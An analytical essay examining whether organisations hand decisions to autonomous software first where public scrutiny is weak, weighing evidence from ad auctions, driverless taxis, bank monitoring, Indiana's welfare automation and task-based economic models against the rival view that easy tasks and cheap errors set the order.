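# Are autonomous AI systems deployed first where public scrutiny is weak?

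## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Organisations hand decisions over to software at different speeds, and one proposed explanation is that they face different levels of public scrutiny. On this view, the less outsiders see of a field, the sooner people in it stop approving each decision, so autonomous systems would come first to areas such as bank back offices, online advertising, military targeting, and government and corporate purchasing. No standard study settles whether this is true, and the claim can mean several things that need different evidence.

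Online advertising is a good example of a decision nobody watches. While a web page loads, its publisher auctions the ad space, and advertisers' software bids to reach the visitor. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, described the process in its *Update report into adtech and real time bidding* (2019). An auction takes milliseconds, the system places billions of advertisements a day, and a single visit can put someone's personal data in front of hundreds of organisations. No person could approve each sale in that time. The regulator listed "invisible processing" among the risks. In a survey it commissioned, the share of people who found it acceptable for advertisements to fund free content fell from 63% to 36% after they heard how the auctions worked.

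Driverless taxis operate on public streets, where other people can film their mistakes. In June 2026 a motorist in Inglewood, California, filmed a Waymo taxi on the wrong side of a double yellow line (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo car caught driving in wrong lane amid World Cup traffic*, 2026). That November, *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) described footage of another Waymo in San Francisco trying to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Cameras can also lead to official investigations. School buses in Austin, Texas, carry them, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation after the district documented 23 occasions on which Waymo taxis passed its buses illegally (Education Week, 2026). Similar incidents in Atlanta and elsewhere had already prompted a preliminary inquiry by the federal highway safety regulator and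 a voluntary software recall by Waymo (Axios, *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times*, 2025).

Both systems act without a person approving each decision, and the taxi does so in full public view, so this contrast is not good evidence for the claim. The systems clearly differ in how soon outsiders learn of a mistake and whom they can complain to. Whether that difference also affects when an organisation hands a decision over to an AI system is a separate question that is harder to answer.

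### What "hidden" can mean

**Visibility** is how easily people outside an organisation can find out that a system is in use and what it does. It comes in degrees. A news site's reader sees an advertisement but not the auction that placed it. A pedestrian can see that a taxi has no driver, but not why it made a particular turn.

**Salience** is how much attention the public and politicians give a use, whether or not they could see it if they looked. The idea comes from political science, where Pepper Culpepper, in a book on the rules for corporate takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, defined an issue's political salience as "its importance to the average voter, relative to other political issues". *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, explains his argument that while voters are indifferent, managers tend to get the rules they want, because they lobby well and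 because legislators and reporters defer to their expertise. Their advantage shrinks once the public takes an interest, as it did in auditors' conflicts of interest after the energy company Enron collapsed. Takeover rules were never secret, so a subject can be visible and still get little attention. Culpepper was writing about corporate governance, so applying his argument to automation needs its own evidence.

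Visibility can increase salience. Scripps News' *Viral Waymo crashes put driverless cars in the spotlight* links the public's closer interest in the safety of Waymo's taxis partly to a widely shared video of one driving within feet of a man police had ordered to the ground. **Scrutiny** means examination by someone who can demand answers, such as a regulator, a court, a legislature or a newspaper. Watching a video does not count as scrutiny, because viewers cannot compel a company to explain itself. **Internal supervision** is checking by the organisation's own staff.

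An automated system can have low public visibility and still receive considerable scrutiny and internal supervision. The checks that banks run on payments are an example. American banks must look for signs of money laundering and report what they find, and they use automated surveillance for much of this work. Customers see almost none of it, but bank examiners see a good deal. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* is part of the manual of the FFIEC, the council that sets common examination standards for US bank regulators. It describes both internal supervision, for which banks should assign enough staff to research and report suspicious activity, and outside scrutiny, in which examiners test the monitoring itself. Examiners draw a sample of accounts, record how they chose it, and base its size on weaknesses in the monitoring system and the findings of earlier examinations.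 It would therefore be a mistake to count these checks as a case of weak scrutiny because the public cannot see them.

Scrutiny can also change without the public noticing. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, replaced its guidance on the risks of banks' models and withdrew, among other things, a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The new guidance is not enforceable, and it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Examiners can still test a bank's monitoring under their manual, but the guidance may now be less specific for the newest software than for old statistical models.

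Testing the claim therefore requires specifying which of these properties it is about. Bank payment checks, for instance, could count as an example if the claim is about visibility, but not if it is about scrutiny by regulators.

### A ladder of autonomy

The other term that needs defining is "autonomous". Autonomy here means the share and importance of decisions that take effect without a person approving each one. Engineers have graded it for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea machines. The scale, reprinted in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Four levels are enough to compare fields. The bank in the right-hand column is an invented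 example.

| Rung | What the software does | A suspicious payment |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends | Proposes an action and waits for approval | Software flags the payment and a clerk decides whether to block it |
| Acts unless stopped | Goes ahead unless a person steps in | Software blocks it after ten minutes unless the clerk objects |
| Acts and reports | Acts at once and informs a person afterwards | Software blocks it and the clerk reads the list next morning |
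| Acts unreviewed | Acts, with no routine check | Software blocks it and nobody looks unless the customer complains |

The lowest level of autonomy is often called decision support, because a person formally decides. The difference between levels is clearest when the stakes are high. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) gives the example of a model that sorts patients in an overcrowded hospital. The same model could be used in two ways. In one, a nurse reviews each preliminary finding before anything happens. In the other, which is fully automated, a patient whom the model classes as ineligible for emergency care cannot get it.

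An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. Because people choose the level of autonomy, rather than capability alone fixing it, public scrutiny could be one influence on that choice, along with cost, law and habit.

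The ladder simplifies autonomy, because an agent can be on different rungs for different decisions. In the scheme that Feng and colleagues propose, for example, an agent at the fourth of five levels works alone until it meets a situation that someone has marked as risky, and then asks for approval. The definition of autonomy refers to the share and weight of decisions to account for this variation. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* raises a more basic objection, that one-dimensional scales assume more automation must mean less human control, when good design can provide plenty of both. The objection is fair and is a reason to record internal supervision separately from the rung.

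The date when work counts as automated depends on the level of autonomy required. Anthropic sells a programming agent called Claude Code that by default asks the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users nonetheless switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns against 5% for beginners. So the same product was recommending actions to some programmers and acting unless stopped for others. Dating automation from the first use of such a tool will therefore give a different year than dating it from when most of the work goes through without approval.

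Which of two fields deployed first can depend on the level of autonomy being compared. Suppose, with made-up dates, that a bank began taking software's advice on payments in 2005 and stopped reviewing its decisions in 2025, while a taxi firm put automated cars on the road with a supervising driver in 2017 and removed the driver in 2020. The bank is twelve years ahead if deployment means first use, but the taxi firm is five years ahead if it means the end of routine human checking. Both comparisons can be accurate, yet they support opposite conclusions about which kind of field goes first. A deployment order is meaningful only for a stated level of autonomy, and only if deployment means use in real cases with real effects, excluding trials and demonstrations.

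### Three claims and the evidence each needs

"Automation starts where nobody is looking" combines three claims. The order claim is that less visible fields reach a given rung before more visible ones. The causal claim is that they get there earlier because few outsiders are watching. The forecast is that the next generation of AI, especially agents, will spread in the same way.

To test the order claim, a researcher would choose a rung, list fields, rate how visible each was before automation, and only then look up the deployment dates. The rating has to come first because a later scandal can make a field seem to have been visible all along. The list also has to include hidden fields where people still decide and public fields where machines took over early, since a collection of famous exposés would leave out both. The records are biased too. A hidden system may leave no public trace of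 its first day, which makes hidden fields seem to have automated later than they did. Journalists create the opposite bias by seeking out secret systems. Nobody knows how large either distortion is.

Even if autonomous systems do appear first where scrutiny is weak, that would not show that weak scrutiny is the reason. Advertising auctions are hard to see, but they are also entirely digital and too fast for human approval, and a mistake in any one of them costs little. Any of these might explain why software runs them. Separating the explanations requires cases where visibility varies but the task stays much the same. Two organisations might do similar work in different degrees of public view, or a leak or lawsuit might suddenly expose one of them. If managers then return control to a person, publicity probably mattered. Scrutiny can also change a system's behaviour without reducing its autonomy.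 Waymo's recall after the school bus incidents changed how its cars drive, but they still drive themselves. Records of managers weighing the risk of bad publicity before a launch would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely get to read them.

The causal claim could also be true while the order claim is false. Weak public scrutiny might bring deployment forward by a year or two in every field it affects, while the difficulty of the work still has more influence on which fields come first.

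Testing the forecast requires current data on agents and predictions made in advance that specify a field, a rung and a date. Some of the current data leaves room for causes other than capability. Anthropic found that the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and that the growth was smooth rather than jumping with each new model. It concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than users were giving them. It offered growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product as explanations, but not weak public scrutiny.

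An agent's level of autonomy is hard to measure in wider surveys. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, catalogued 177,436 publicly listed tools for agents and estimated from downloads that tools for taking action, as opposed to reading or analysing, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. This is a large shift in what agents can do, but it doesn't show who approves their actions because, as Stein notes, autonomy depends on how people configure an agent rather than on its tools. An earlier survey that he cites found that 68% of those deploying agents typically let them take at most ten steps before a person intervened. The catalogue also covers only public tools, and Anthropic cannot see whether a customer's staff check an agent's work later. The forecast concerns private systems in little-watched institutions, which such data is most likely to miss.

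The claim is most likely to hold in four fields. Back-office finance is the checking, matching and paying behind a customer's account. Online advertising sells people's attention through auctions that few of them know about. Military targeting support helps officers find and rank possible targets, usually under official secrecy. Procurement, which means choosing suppliers and agreeing terms, seldom interests anyone beyond the bidders.

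There are two rival views. One is that organisations first deploy autonomous systems where the task is easy and a wrong decision would do them little direct harm, leaving aside any publicity. The other is that visible consumer uses come first and back-office uses follow.

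## The case that automation comes first where scrutiny is weak

There are two reasons to expect organisations to automate early where scrutiny is weak. The first is that nobody may be paying attention, so a manager who hands decisions to software risks little embarrassment. The second is that the people affected may know what is happening but lack the power to hold anyone accountable. Culpepper's research on takeover rules best supports the argument about attention. Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist at the University at Albany, developed the argument about power from her work on American public services.

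### When nobody is looking

In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, the last chapter of *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010), Culpepper argues that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". His evidence comes from hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against the wishes of its managers. Takeovers can cost employees their jobs and undo bargains between workers and managers, so an issue can draw little public attention even when the stakes are high.

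France and Germany make the most striking comparison. Hostile takeovers remained rare in Germany, while managers of large French companies gave up the strategic shareholdings that had kept unwelcome buyers away, as Culpepper recounts in the chapter *The Managerial Origins of Institutional Divergence in France and Germany*. Their leaders' speeches suggested the opposite. The German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, expressed openness to hostile bids in 1999, and the French prime minister, Dominique de Villepin, called for "economic patriotism" in 2005. Culpepper traces the difference between the countries to what managers wanted. During the 1990s many French firms had begun to grow by buying other companies, and their managers came to favour an open market. German managers had different preferences and also got what they wanted.

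In the Netherlands, managers won by making sure that little changed. The Peters Committee of 1997, chaired by a former chief executive and with no union members, drew up forty recommendations for a voluntary code of corporate governance, which Dutch companies essentially ignored. In *Quiet politics*, Culpepper writes that scholars of corporate finance treat the committee as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but he counts it as a success for the managers who dominated it, because they wanted above all to keep their takeover defences. The Japanese case is less clear. Long-term shareholders stopped protecting Japanese companies between 1996 and 2005, and takeover disputes moved to the courts, but the book's chapter on Japan, *Managers, Bureaucrats, and Institutional Change in Japan*, does not settle how far the takeover market had opened.

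In *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay*, Culpepper argues that elected politicians did not step in because a party gains few votes by fighting managers over an issue that neither voters nor the media care about. Social Democratic parties in the Netherlands, Sweden, France and Germany readily switched their positions on corporate governance, which suggests that ideology was not driving the rules.

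Voters do have opinions about executive pay. The collapse of the airline Swissair in 2001 showed the Swiss public how much managers could earn even when their companies failed. In 2006, campaigners launched a popular initiative against "fat-cat salaries". Business opposed it, but it passed in March 2013 with 67.9% of the vote (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021, *Quiet Politics and the power of business*). Swiss managers still had their money and lobbyists, but these were not enough to defeat the initiative once the public cared about the issue.

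### From writing rules to using software

These findings are about rule-making, so applying them to the use of software is an inference. The link could be legal, since managers who shape the rules can keep out requirements that a person approve each decision. It could also be managers' own caution, if they hold back from automating where they fear bad publicity, even though the law allows it. The French case is closest to the second possibility. The shareholdings that protected French companies were informal arrangements, so managers could dismantle them without going to Parliament. Similarly, a manager who stops having clerks approve each payment often needs no new law.

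Some evidence suggests that public opinion affects what companies do as well as what the law requires of them. Kuhnen and Niessen (2009), in *Is Executive Compensation Shaped by Public Attitudes?*, found that after the public's view of executive pay temporarily worsened, chief executives' total pay fell and companies relied less on stock options. Pay was also lower in American states whose residents were likely to be more concerned about income inequality. But listed companies publish their chief executives' pay by name. A decision to remove a human check from a payments system is usually neither published nor linked to a named person, so public opinion may have less effect on it.

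A bigger gap in the inference is that quiet politics gives managers what they want, and they may not want automation. Takeover rules drew little public attention in either France or Germany, yet France had an open takeover market and Germany a closed one. Similarly, a department that nobody watches could keep its clerks for decades because its head likes having a large staff, or because no outsider complains about the expense. The argument therefore holds only if managers in fields with little scrutiny see a gain in automating and fear of publicity is what holds back managers elsewhere.

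### A rule for when to automate

With that premise added, a simple rule can express the argument. An operator automates a decision when

b > e(h + s × r)

Here b is what the operator saves per decision by removing the person, and e is the software's error rate. A wrong decision directly costs the operator h. The chance that an error becomes public is s, and the publicity then costs the operator r. The right-hand side is the expected cost of errors per decision, including publicity. The variables s and r represent scrutiny.

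Suppose, with invented figures, that software saves $2 per decision and that each mistake costs $20 to fix, plus another $1,000 if it becomes public. In a field that gets little scrutiny, one mistake in a thousand becomes public, so the average mistake costs $21, including $1 for publicity. Automation then saves money as long as the software gets fewer than 9.5% of decisions wrong ($2 divided by $21). In a closely watched field, one mistake in ten becomes public, so the average mistake costs $120, and automation saves money only if the software gets fewer than 1.7% of decisions wrong.

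If the software's error rate is the same in both fields and halves every year, it takes about two and a half years to fall from 9.5% to 1.7%, so the hidden field starts that much earlier. A larger saving per decision doesn't change this gap, because it raises both thresholds in the same proportion. Slower progress would widen the gap, to about five years if error rates halved only every two years.

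The calculation shows that weak scrutiny could lead one of two otherwise identical fields to automate considerably sooner. It is not evidence that real managers reason this way or that the real values are close to the ones used here. It also leaves out human error. If clerks already get 5% of decisions wrong, an operator should count only the errors that software adds, and might automate sooner in both fields.

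A high volume of decisions can also make mistakes harder to hide. An operator who makes a million decisions a year with a 9.5% error rate produces about 95,000 mistakes. If only one in a thousand becomes public, that is still 95 a year, and a reporter or lawyer may notice the pattern, which makes the other mistakes more likely to become public too. Unlike a person whose benefits stop, someone who was not shown an advertisement never learns that a decision went wrong, so a high-volume field like advertising can stay hidden more easily.

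### Can a field be quiet by nature?

The worked example treats the chance and the cost of publicity as facts about a field, like its error cost. Morgan and Ibsen object to treating salience this way. They call salience "socially constructed" and argue that it depends on who sets the agenda and who mobilises, so it can change quickly. In a British poll of March 2014, only 13% of adults named Europe among their top three concerns for the next election. Two years later the country voted to leave the European Union, and the issue came to dominate its politics.

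Businesses can also draw public attention to an issue on purpose. Morgan and Ibsen describe how German banks campaigned against European rules on the capital they must hold, a technical matter that few people outside banking would have followed. The banks persuaded other businesses and unions that the rules would reduce lending to small and medium-sized firms. The campaign was noisy, and the rules became looser. So publicity doesn't always hurt a company, and r can even be negative for an operator that looks good in public. For example, a firm proud of its driverless taxis may want people to film them.

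The objection raises the possibility that plans to automate a field cause the weak scrutiny. Operators might keep a system quiet, for instance by putting confidentiality terms in a contract. A researcher who then concluded that weak scrutiny led to early automation would have the causation backwards. This is another reason to rate the scrutiny of each field as it stood before anyone proposed to automate it.

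Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, accepted the criticism that salience often varies with political context, but wrote that many important issues are "characteristically high salience". He listed immigration, free trade, executive pay and income taxes, which voters in most places care about even though their interest rises and falls. Morgan and Ibsen concede in turn that more technical issues are less likely to become noisy, and that some technical standards are unlikely ever to attract much attention. Finance, by contrast, always had the potential to become noisy because it affects so many people.

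The two positions are close enough to leave the claim usable. Average levels of public attention probably last long enough to support a forecast of a few years about broad groups of fields, such as payment processing compared with policing. They are a poor basis for ranking individual fields or assuming that a field with little attention now will continue to get little. But if the public ignores technical work, as the concession about technical issues suggests, and software does such work well, then fields with little scrutiny would automate early even if managers never considered publicity.

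Culpepper's later work suggests that publicity could do an operator either less or more harm than expected. In his 2021 article, he described the media as the feedback mechanism through which voters discipline governments, and warned that it works only when people get the same news. Different outlets now often cover different stories, so an error could be public and still do the operator very little harm. But in a Kellogg Institute transcript, he explains that the corporate scandals he studied with Taeku Lee reveal "latent opinion", a desire for economic regulation. Grossmann (2026), in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, summarises their finding that scandals can often mobilise the public enough to overcome big business power. A manager who judges the harm from publicity by the current lack of public concern may therefore greatly underestimate it. That mistake would encourage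 early automation in fields that get little attention and make the eventual backlash worse.

### When those affected cannot make themselves heard

Eubanks starts with people who are keenly aware of automated systems. For her book, she interviewed poor and working-class families before officials and engineers, and the families felt "targeted", according to Harvard Law School's account of a talk she gave. Michigan Radio (2014) reported on an article in which she had made her argument before the book, advising anyone who wanted to predict the future of surveillance to ask poor communities. One woman had told her that the state used electronic food-benefit cards as a "tracking device".

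She told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication, that new tools are first tested in "low-rights environments", meaning places where people already expect to trade one right, such as privacy, for another, such as food or housing. After that, she said, "they'll come for everyone". In Los Angeles, for example, homeless people who wanted housing had to answer questions about unprotected sex, drug running and open warrants, and 168 agencies could see the answers. People filling in that survey know that the system exists and what questions it includes, but refusing means giving up a chance of a home.

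Eubanks also made this argument about deployment order as a forecast. She said that after fifty years of digital experiments on the poor, the designers of these systems were turning to programmes that serve the middle class, including Social Security, disability and unemployment benefits, and Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans.

Her main example of automated eligibility is Indiana. In 2006 Governor Mitch Daniels announced that he would modernise the state's welfare system, which he described as full of errors, fraud and waste. That December the state gave IBM a ten-year contract worth $1.3 billion. Wu and Meyer (2023) report in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* that each family had previously had a local caseworker who guided it through its application. Under IBM's system, people applied online or by telephone, a computerised queue passed pieces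 of their case to whichever worker was free, and they reached a different person every time they called.

Claimants could now be refused over a small mistake, such as a single missing document, and the refusal letter did not explain what was wrong. IBM required electronic copies of all records, so claimants had to resend whatever the old offices held on paper. About 11,000 documents were waiting to be processed in December 2007, and by early 2009 almost 283,000 had gone missing. Some call-centre workers recommended refusals early to make their work look more timely. Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* suggests they did this because the contract measured how fast the call centres responded but not whether their decisions were right.

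NPR reported that Omega Young, who had ovarian cancer, received a letter in the autumn of 2008 telling her to renew her Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. She rang to say she was in hospital and could not keep the appointment, but the state cut off her benefits for "failure to cooperate". She died on 1 March 2009, the day before she won her appeal.

Young knew about the system, spoke to it by telephone and had a legal right to appeal, so low visibility was not her problem. A wrong decision about someone like her may be quite likely to become known, at least among neighbours and local advocates, but the operator loses little when it does. If the chance of publicity in the invented example stays at one in ten but its cost falls from $1,000 to $10, the tolerable error rate goes back up to 9.5%, the same as in the hidden field. The error cost, h, may also be low,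 because it covers only what the operator pays, not the claimant's lost rent and medicine. If a wrongful refusal costs the agency only $5 in staff time, automation still pays when the software gets one decision in three wrong.

The remedies therefore differ. Publishing a list of automated systems might raise the chance that someone notices an error in a field nobody watches, but Young would have learned nothing new from it. Claimants in her position needed benefits that continued during an appeal, or a contract that penalised wrong decisions.

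### How much Indiana proves

Eubanks told NPR that Indiana's switch to automation led to a million refusals in three years, 54% more than in the three years before. That implies an increase of roughly 350,000, from about 650,000. Automation probably did not cause all of it. IBM's system did not start in any county until October 2007, ten months after the contract, and the state stopped its expansion in January 2009, when it covered 59 of Indiana's 92 counties and 48% of the caseload. A statewide total for the three years would therefore include many refusals by offices that had not switched. The recession also began in this period, which would normally bring more applicants and therefore more refusals.

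Wu and Meyer measured the effect better by comparing the automated counties with those that kept their caseworkers, before and after the change. One year after automation, enrolment had fallen by 15% in food assistance, 24% in cash welfare for families and 4% in Medicaid. Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower four years after the state had abandoned the system. People who lost benefits at renewal tended to be needier than those who kept them, but the new obstacles at first application mostly deterred less needy people. Automation therefore did a lot of harm, though it did not by itself cause all of the million refusals.

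The Indiana case is much weaker evidence about where automation comes first than about the harm it does. IBM started with twelve relatively rural counties and left the most populous until later. According to court documents that Wu and Meyer cite, this was because big counties would be harder to convert. But the automated counties were also poorer and relied more on welfare than the rest, so the rollout is also consistent with a preference for places that reporters seldom visit. Daniels had earlier put the state's toll roads and prison meals into private hands, so his enthusiasm for contractors was not limited to welfare.

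Indiana's welfare system also drew public attention in the mid-2000s, when state officials dealt with several well-publicised frauds. In one, a caseworker and members of a church congregation took $62,000 in benefits. Officials argued that close relationships between caseworkers and families invited such schemes. Publicity about human misconduct was thus an argument for automating, even though Indiana's rate of errors in food assistance in 2007 was only slightly above the national average and below those of Ohio and Michigan. The rule does not account for this, since it covers only the embarrassment that software can cause. Where the public is angrier about benefits paid wrongly than about benefits wrongly refused, more attention could make automation come sooner.

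The system's autonomy is also debatable. Indiana made the final decision on who was eligible, while IBM processed the cases. On the ladder of autonomy this is formally decision support, although a state employee facing a file with a missing document had little reason to look further. Indiana is therefore a better example of an agency removing human help and judgement from a process than of software acting alone.

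The claimants did have some power. The expansion stopped fifteen months after the first counties switched, and the state ended the contract that December, seven years early. Texas similarly hired the consultancy Accenture in 2005 to computerise eligibility decisions for children's health insurance, then cancelled the contract in 2007 after a trial in two counties wrongly cut off thousands of cases. Claimants' weak rights may have helped the states start these projects but not keep them going.

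Eubanks told NPR that she could have written about three automated services that worked well, but chose to report how such systems look to vulnerable families. Her approach is a sound way to find out what automation does to people, but it cannot show that the poor got it first. Showing that would require the dates when programmes for richer people reached the same level of automation. Wu and Meyer provide one side of that comparison. In 2002, ten states had online applications, call centres or telephone interviews for food assistance, and by 2016 every state had at least one of them. Without matching dates for Social Security or Medicare, those figures show how quickly automation spread among programmes for the poor, but not whether it started there.

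## The case that easy tasks and cheap errors decide the order

The main rival explanation is that, regardless of public scrutiny, software first takes over tasks where the inputs are already digital, the rules rarely change, someone can check the result quickly and mistakes can be undone. Matching invoices to payments has all these features. A company could automate it early because it was easy, and few outsiders would notice because the work is dull.

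On this view, low visibility is a by-product of choosing tasks that are easy to automate and whose errors are easy to correct. The public rarely sees work done on a screen, stable rules make little news, and a clerk who can reverse an error may do so before anyone complains.

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that develop AI agents. The teams said they deployed agents inside their own organisations first because errors there did less harm and staff were on hand to supervise. These reasons support the view that developers start where tasks are easier and errors matter less. But internal tools are also harder for outsiders to see, and people rarely tell an interviewer that they chose a setting to avoid scrutiny. Systems that faced customers worked under tighter restrictions, which Pan and colleagues attribute to economic consequences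 and to trust. Since trust is at least partly a matter of reputation, public scrutiny may have contributed to those restrictions.

### Routine tasks

The economic version of this argument starts with *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), in which Autor, Levy and Murnane treated jobs as bundles of tasks and asked which of them a computer could perform. They called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit rules, such as monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. Driving through city traffic was nonroutine, because drivers cannot state the rules they follow. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had earlier described this problem as "We can know more than we can tell", and Autor argued in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) that Polanyi's observation predicted much of the later history of computerisation.

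The 2003 model describes production with one equation:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Here Q is output, L_R is routine labour, C is computing power, L_N is nonroutine labour and β is the weight of nonroutine work. Because L_R and C are added together, a computer can replace a worker on routine tasks. When computing gets cheaper, the wage for routine work falls, because employers will not pay a person more for a task than a computer would cost. Cheaper routine work also makes nonroutine jobs more productive, so their pay rises relative to routine pay and some workers move into them. Computers take over the routine tasks those workers leave and do additional routine work as well. The effect is strongest where β is small, so the industries with the most routine work should adopt computers the most.

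Autor and his co-authors tested this prediction on 140 American industries. They measured how much of each industry's work was routine in 1960, before most had computers, and ranked the industries by computer use in 1997. An industry whose routine share was ten percentage points higher in 1960 ranked about 19 percentile points higher in 1997. This is good evidence that ease affects the order, but routine work explained only about a tenth of the variation between industries. Other causes, possibly including scrutiny, could explain much of the rest. The study also measured how many people used computers at work, not how many decisions took effect without a person's approval.

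Some of the paper's examples separate ease of automation from public visibility. Computers took over parts of the work of bookkeepers, whom the public seldom met, and of cashiers and telephone operators, whom the public dealt with constantly. Cash machines replaced many of bank tellers' functions in front of customers. Conversely, Autor and colleagues counted reading scrawled handwriting on cheques as nonroutine, along with city driving, even though cheques are often processed out of sight. Difficulty fits these cases better than visibility does, but the examples were chosen to explain what routine work is, and there are too few of them to settle the matter.

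*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) analyses automation through the division of tasks between labour and capital. In its framework, automation lets capital replace labour in a task that people used to do. The immediate effect is to displace workers, and labour's share of the value produced always falls. The paper is about the demand for labour, but its task-by-task approach is also useful for studying deployment order, because a field seldom automates all at once. A payments department might let software match invoices while its staff still telephone suppliers about disputes. For each task, the employer has to decide whether a machine can do it and would be cheaper. The deployment rule in the previous section adds the cost of mistakes to that comparison.

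What counts as an easy task has changed since 2003. Software can now learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, and driverless taxis operate in city traffic, which Autor and his co-authors used as an example of a nonroutine task. Ease now depends less on whether the rules can be written down and more on how quickly the results can be checked. Pan and colleagues found that programming agents were unusual in allowing quick checks, since a developer can compile and test the code. An agent that handles insurance approvals may get feedback only much later, through a financial loss or a delay to a patient's treatment.

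### Slow where safety is at stake

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply similar reasoning to modern AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved by practising and learning from the results. AlphaZero needed only a few hours, since losing a game harmed nobody. Developers could only gradually expose cars to harder conditions, so their progress took more than two decades.

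Narayanan and Kapoor also drew on their earlier list of about 50 uses of software to predict people's behavior or outcomes, including criminal risk and child maltreatment. Most of these uses relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. The two researchers consider safety a major reason for this, because complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A sepsis prediction tool sold by the health software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the inputs used to develop it was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the model learned partly from the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

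These examples are weaker evidence about the order of deployment than about the choice of technique. The 50 uses had "proliferated", in the authors' word, even though most had important consequences for the people concerned. Organisations were slow to adopt complex models for these decisions, but not necessarily slow to use software. The sepsis tool's failures came to light in hospitals that were already using it, so its history shows why caution would have been sensible, but not that hospitals were cautious.

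The AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, criticized Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The paper argues that they looked at the most careful adopters, while the boldest ones determine how quickly AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says they did so largely without their institutions' involvement. Doctors can open a chatbot without waiting the months that a hospital may take to approve a sepsis tool.

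Kapoor and Narayanan replied in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that "deployment is not diffusion". By deployment they meant making a product available, which is little evidence of how often people use it or for what. They argued that most tasks are mundane even in high-risk fields, and doctors reported using AI for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier.

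These figures are far from 76%, but in either case a doctor who consults a chatbot still makes the decision. This use is decision support, so it is weak evidence that autonomous systems reach medicine early. It does suggest that advice from software can spread quickly when employers cannot see it. Even *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that rejects the pair's general view, accepts that adoption is slow where safety is critical.

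The argument about reliability has held up into 2026. Kapoor, Narayanan and fifteen co-authors (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reported that agents' reliability had improved much more slowly than their average accuracy. They also pointed out that developers can train agents on any task precise enough to score automatically, which gives checkable work a further advantage. In their own experiment, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store, but made two errors along the way. It forgot where some login details were stored, and it made up a telephone number for Apple's review form, an error that tests of the app's code would not have caught.

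### When each mistake is expensive

The deployment rule can show how the effects of error cost and visibility compare. Suppose each mistake directly costs the operator $1,000 instead of $20, while the other invented figures from the previous section stay the same, including the $2 saved per decision and the $1,000 cost of publicity. In the hidden field, where one mistake in a thousand becomes public, the average mistake then costs $1,001, and automation pays once the software gets fewer than 0.20% of decisions wrong. In the watched field, where one in ten becomes public, the average mistake costs $1,100 and the threshold is 0.18%.

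| Direct cost of a mistake | Tolerable error rate, hidden field | Tolerable error rate, watched field | Hidden field's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 9.5% | 1.7% | about two and a half years |
| $1,000 | 0.20% | 0.18% | about seven weeks |

The leads again assume that error rates halve every year. Error cost now matters far more than visibility. Software reaches an error rate of 1.7% about three years before it reaches 0.20%, so the watched field with cheap mistakes can automate that much earlier than the hidden field with expensive ones.

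The disagreement between the two explanations therefore depends on how the average cost of publicity per mistake compares with the direct cost of the mistake. Visibility can matter much only where publicity costs more. In this example, the hidden field leads by a year or more only if the average publicity cost in the watched field is at least as large as the direct cost. A $1,000 scandal that follows one mistake in ten adds an average of $100 per mistake, which is a lot if the mistake itself costs $20 but very little if it costs $1,000.

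But serious mistakes usually make bigger news. The seven-week lead assumes that publicity costs $1,000 whether the mistake costs $20 or $1,000. If the cost of publicity also rose fiftyfold, to $50,000, the hidden field's lead would return to two and a half years, although both fields would automate much later than in the cheap-error case. Expensive errors are thus a strong reason to expect late automation, but visibility can still matter when errors are expensive.

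### Who pays for the mistake

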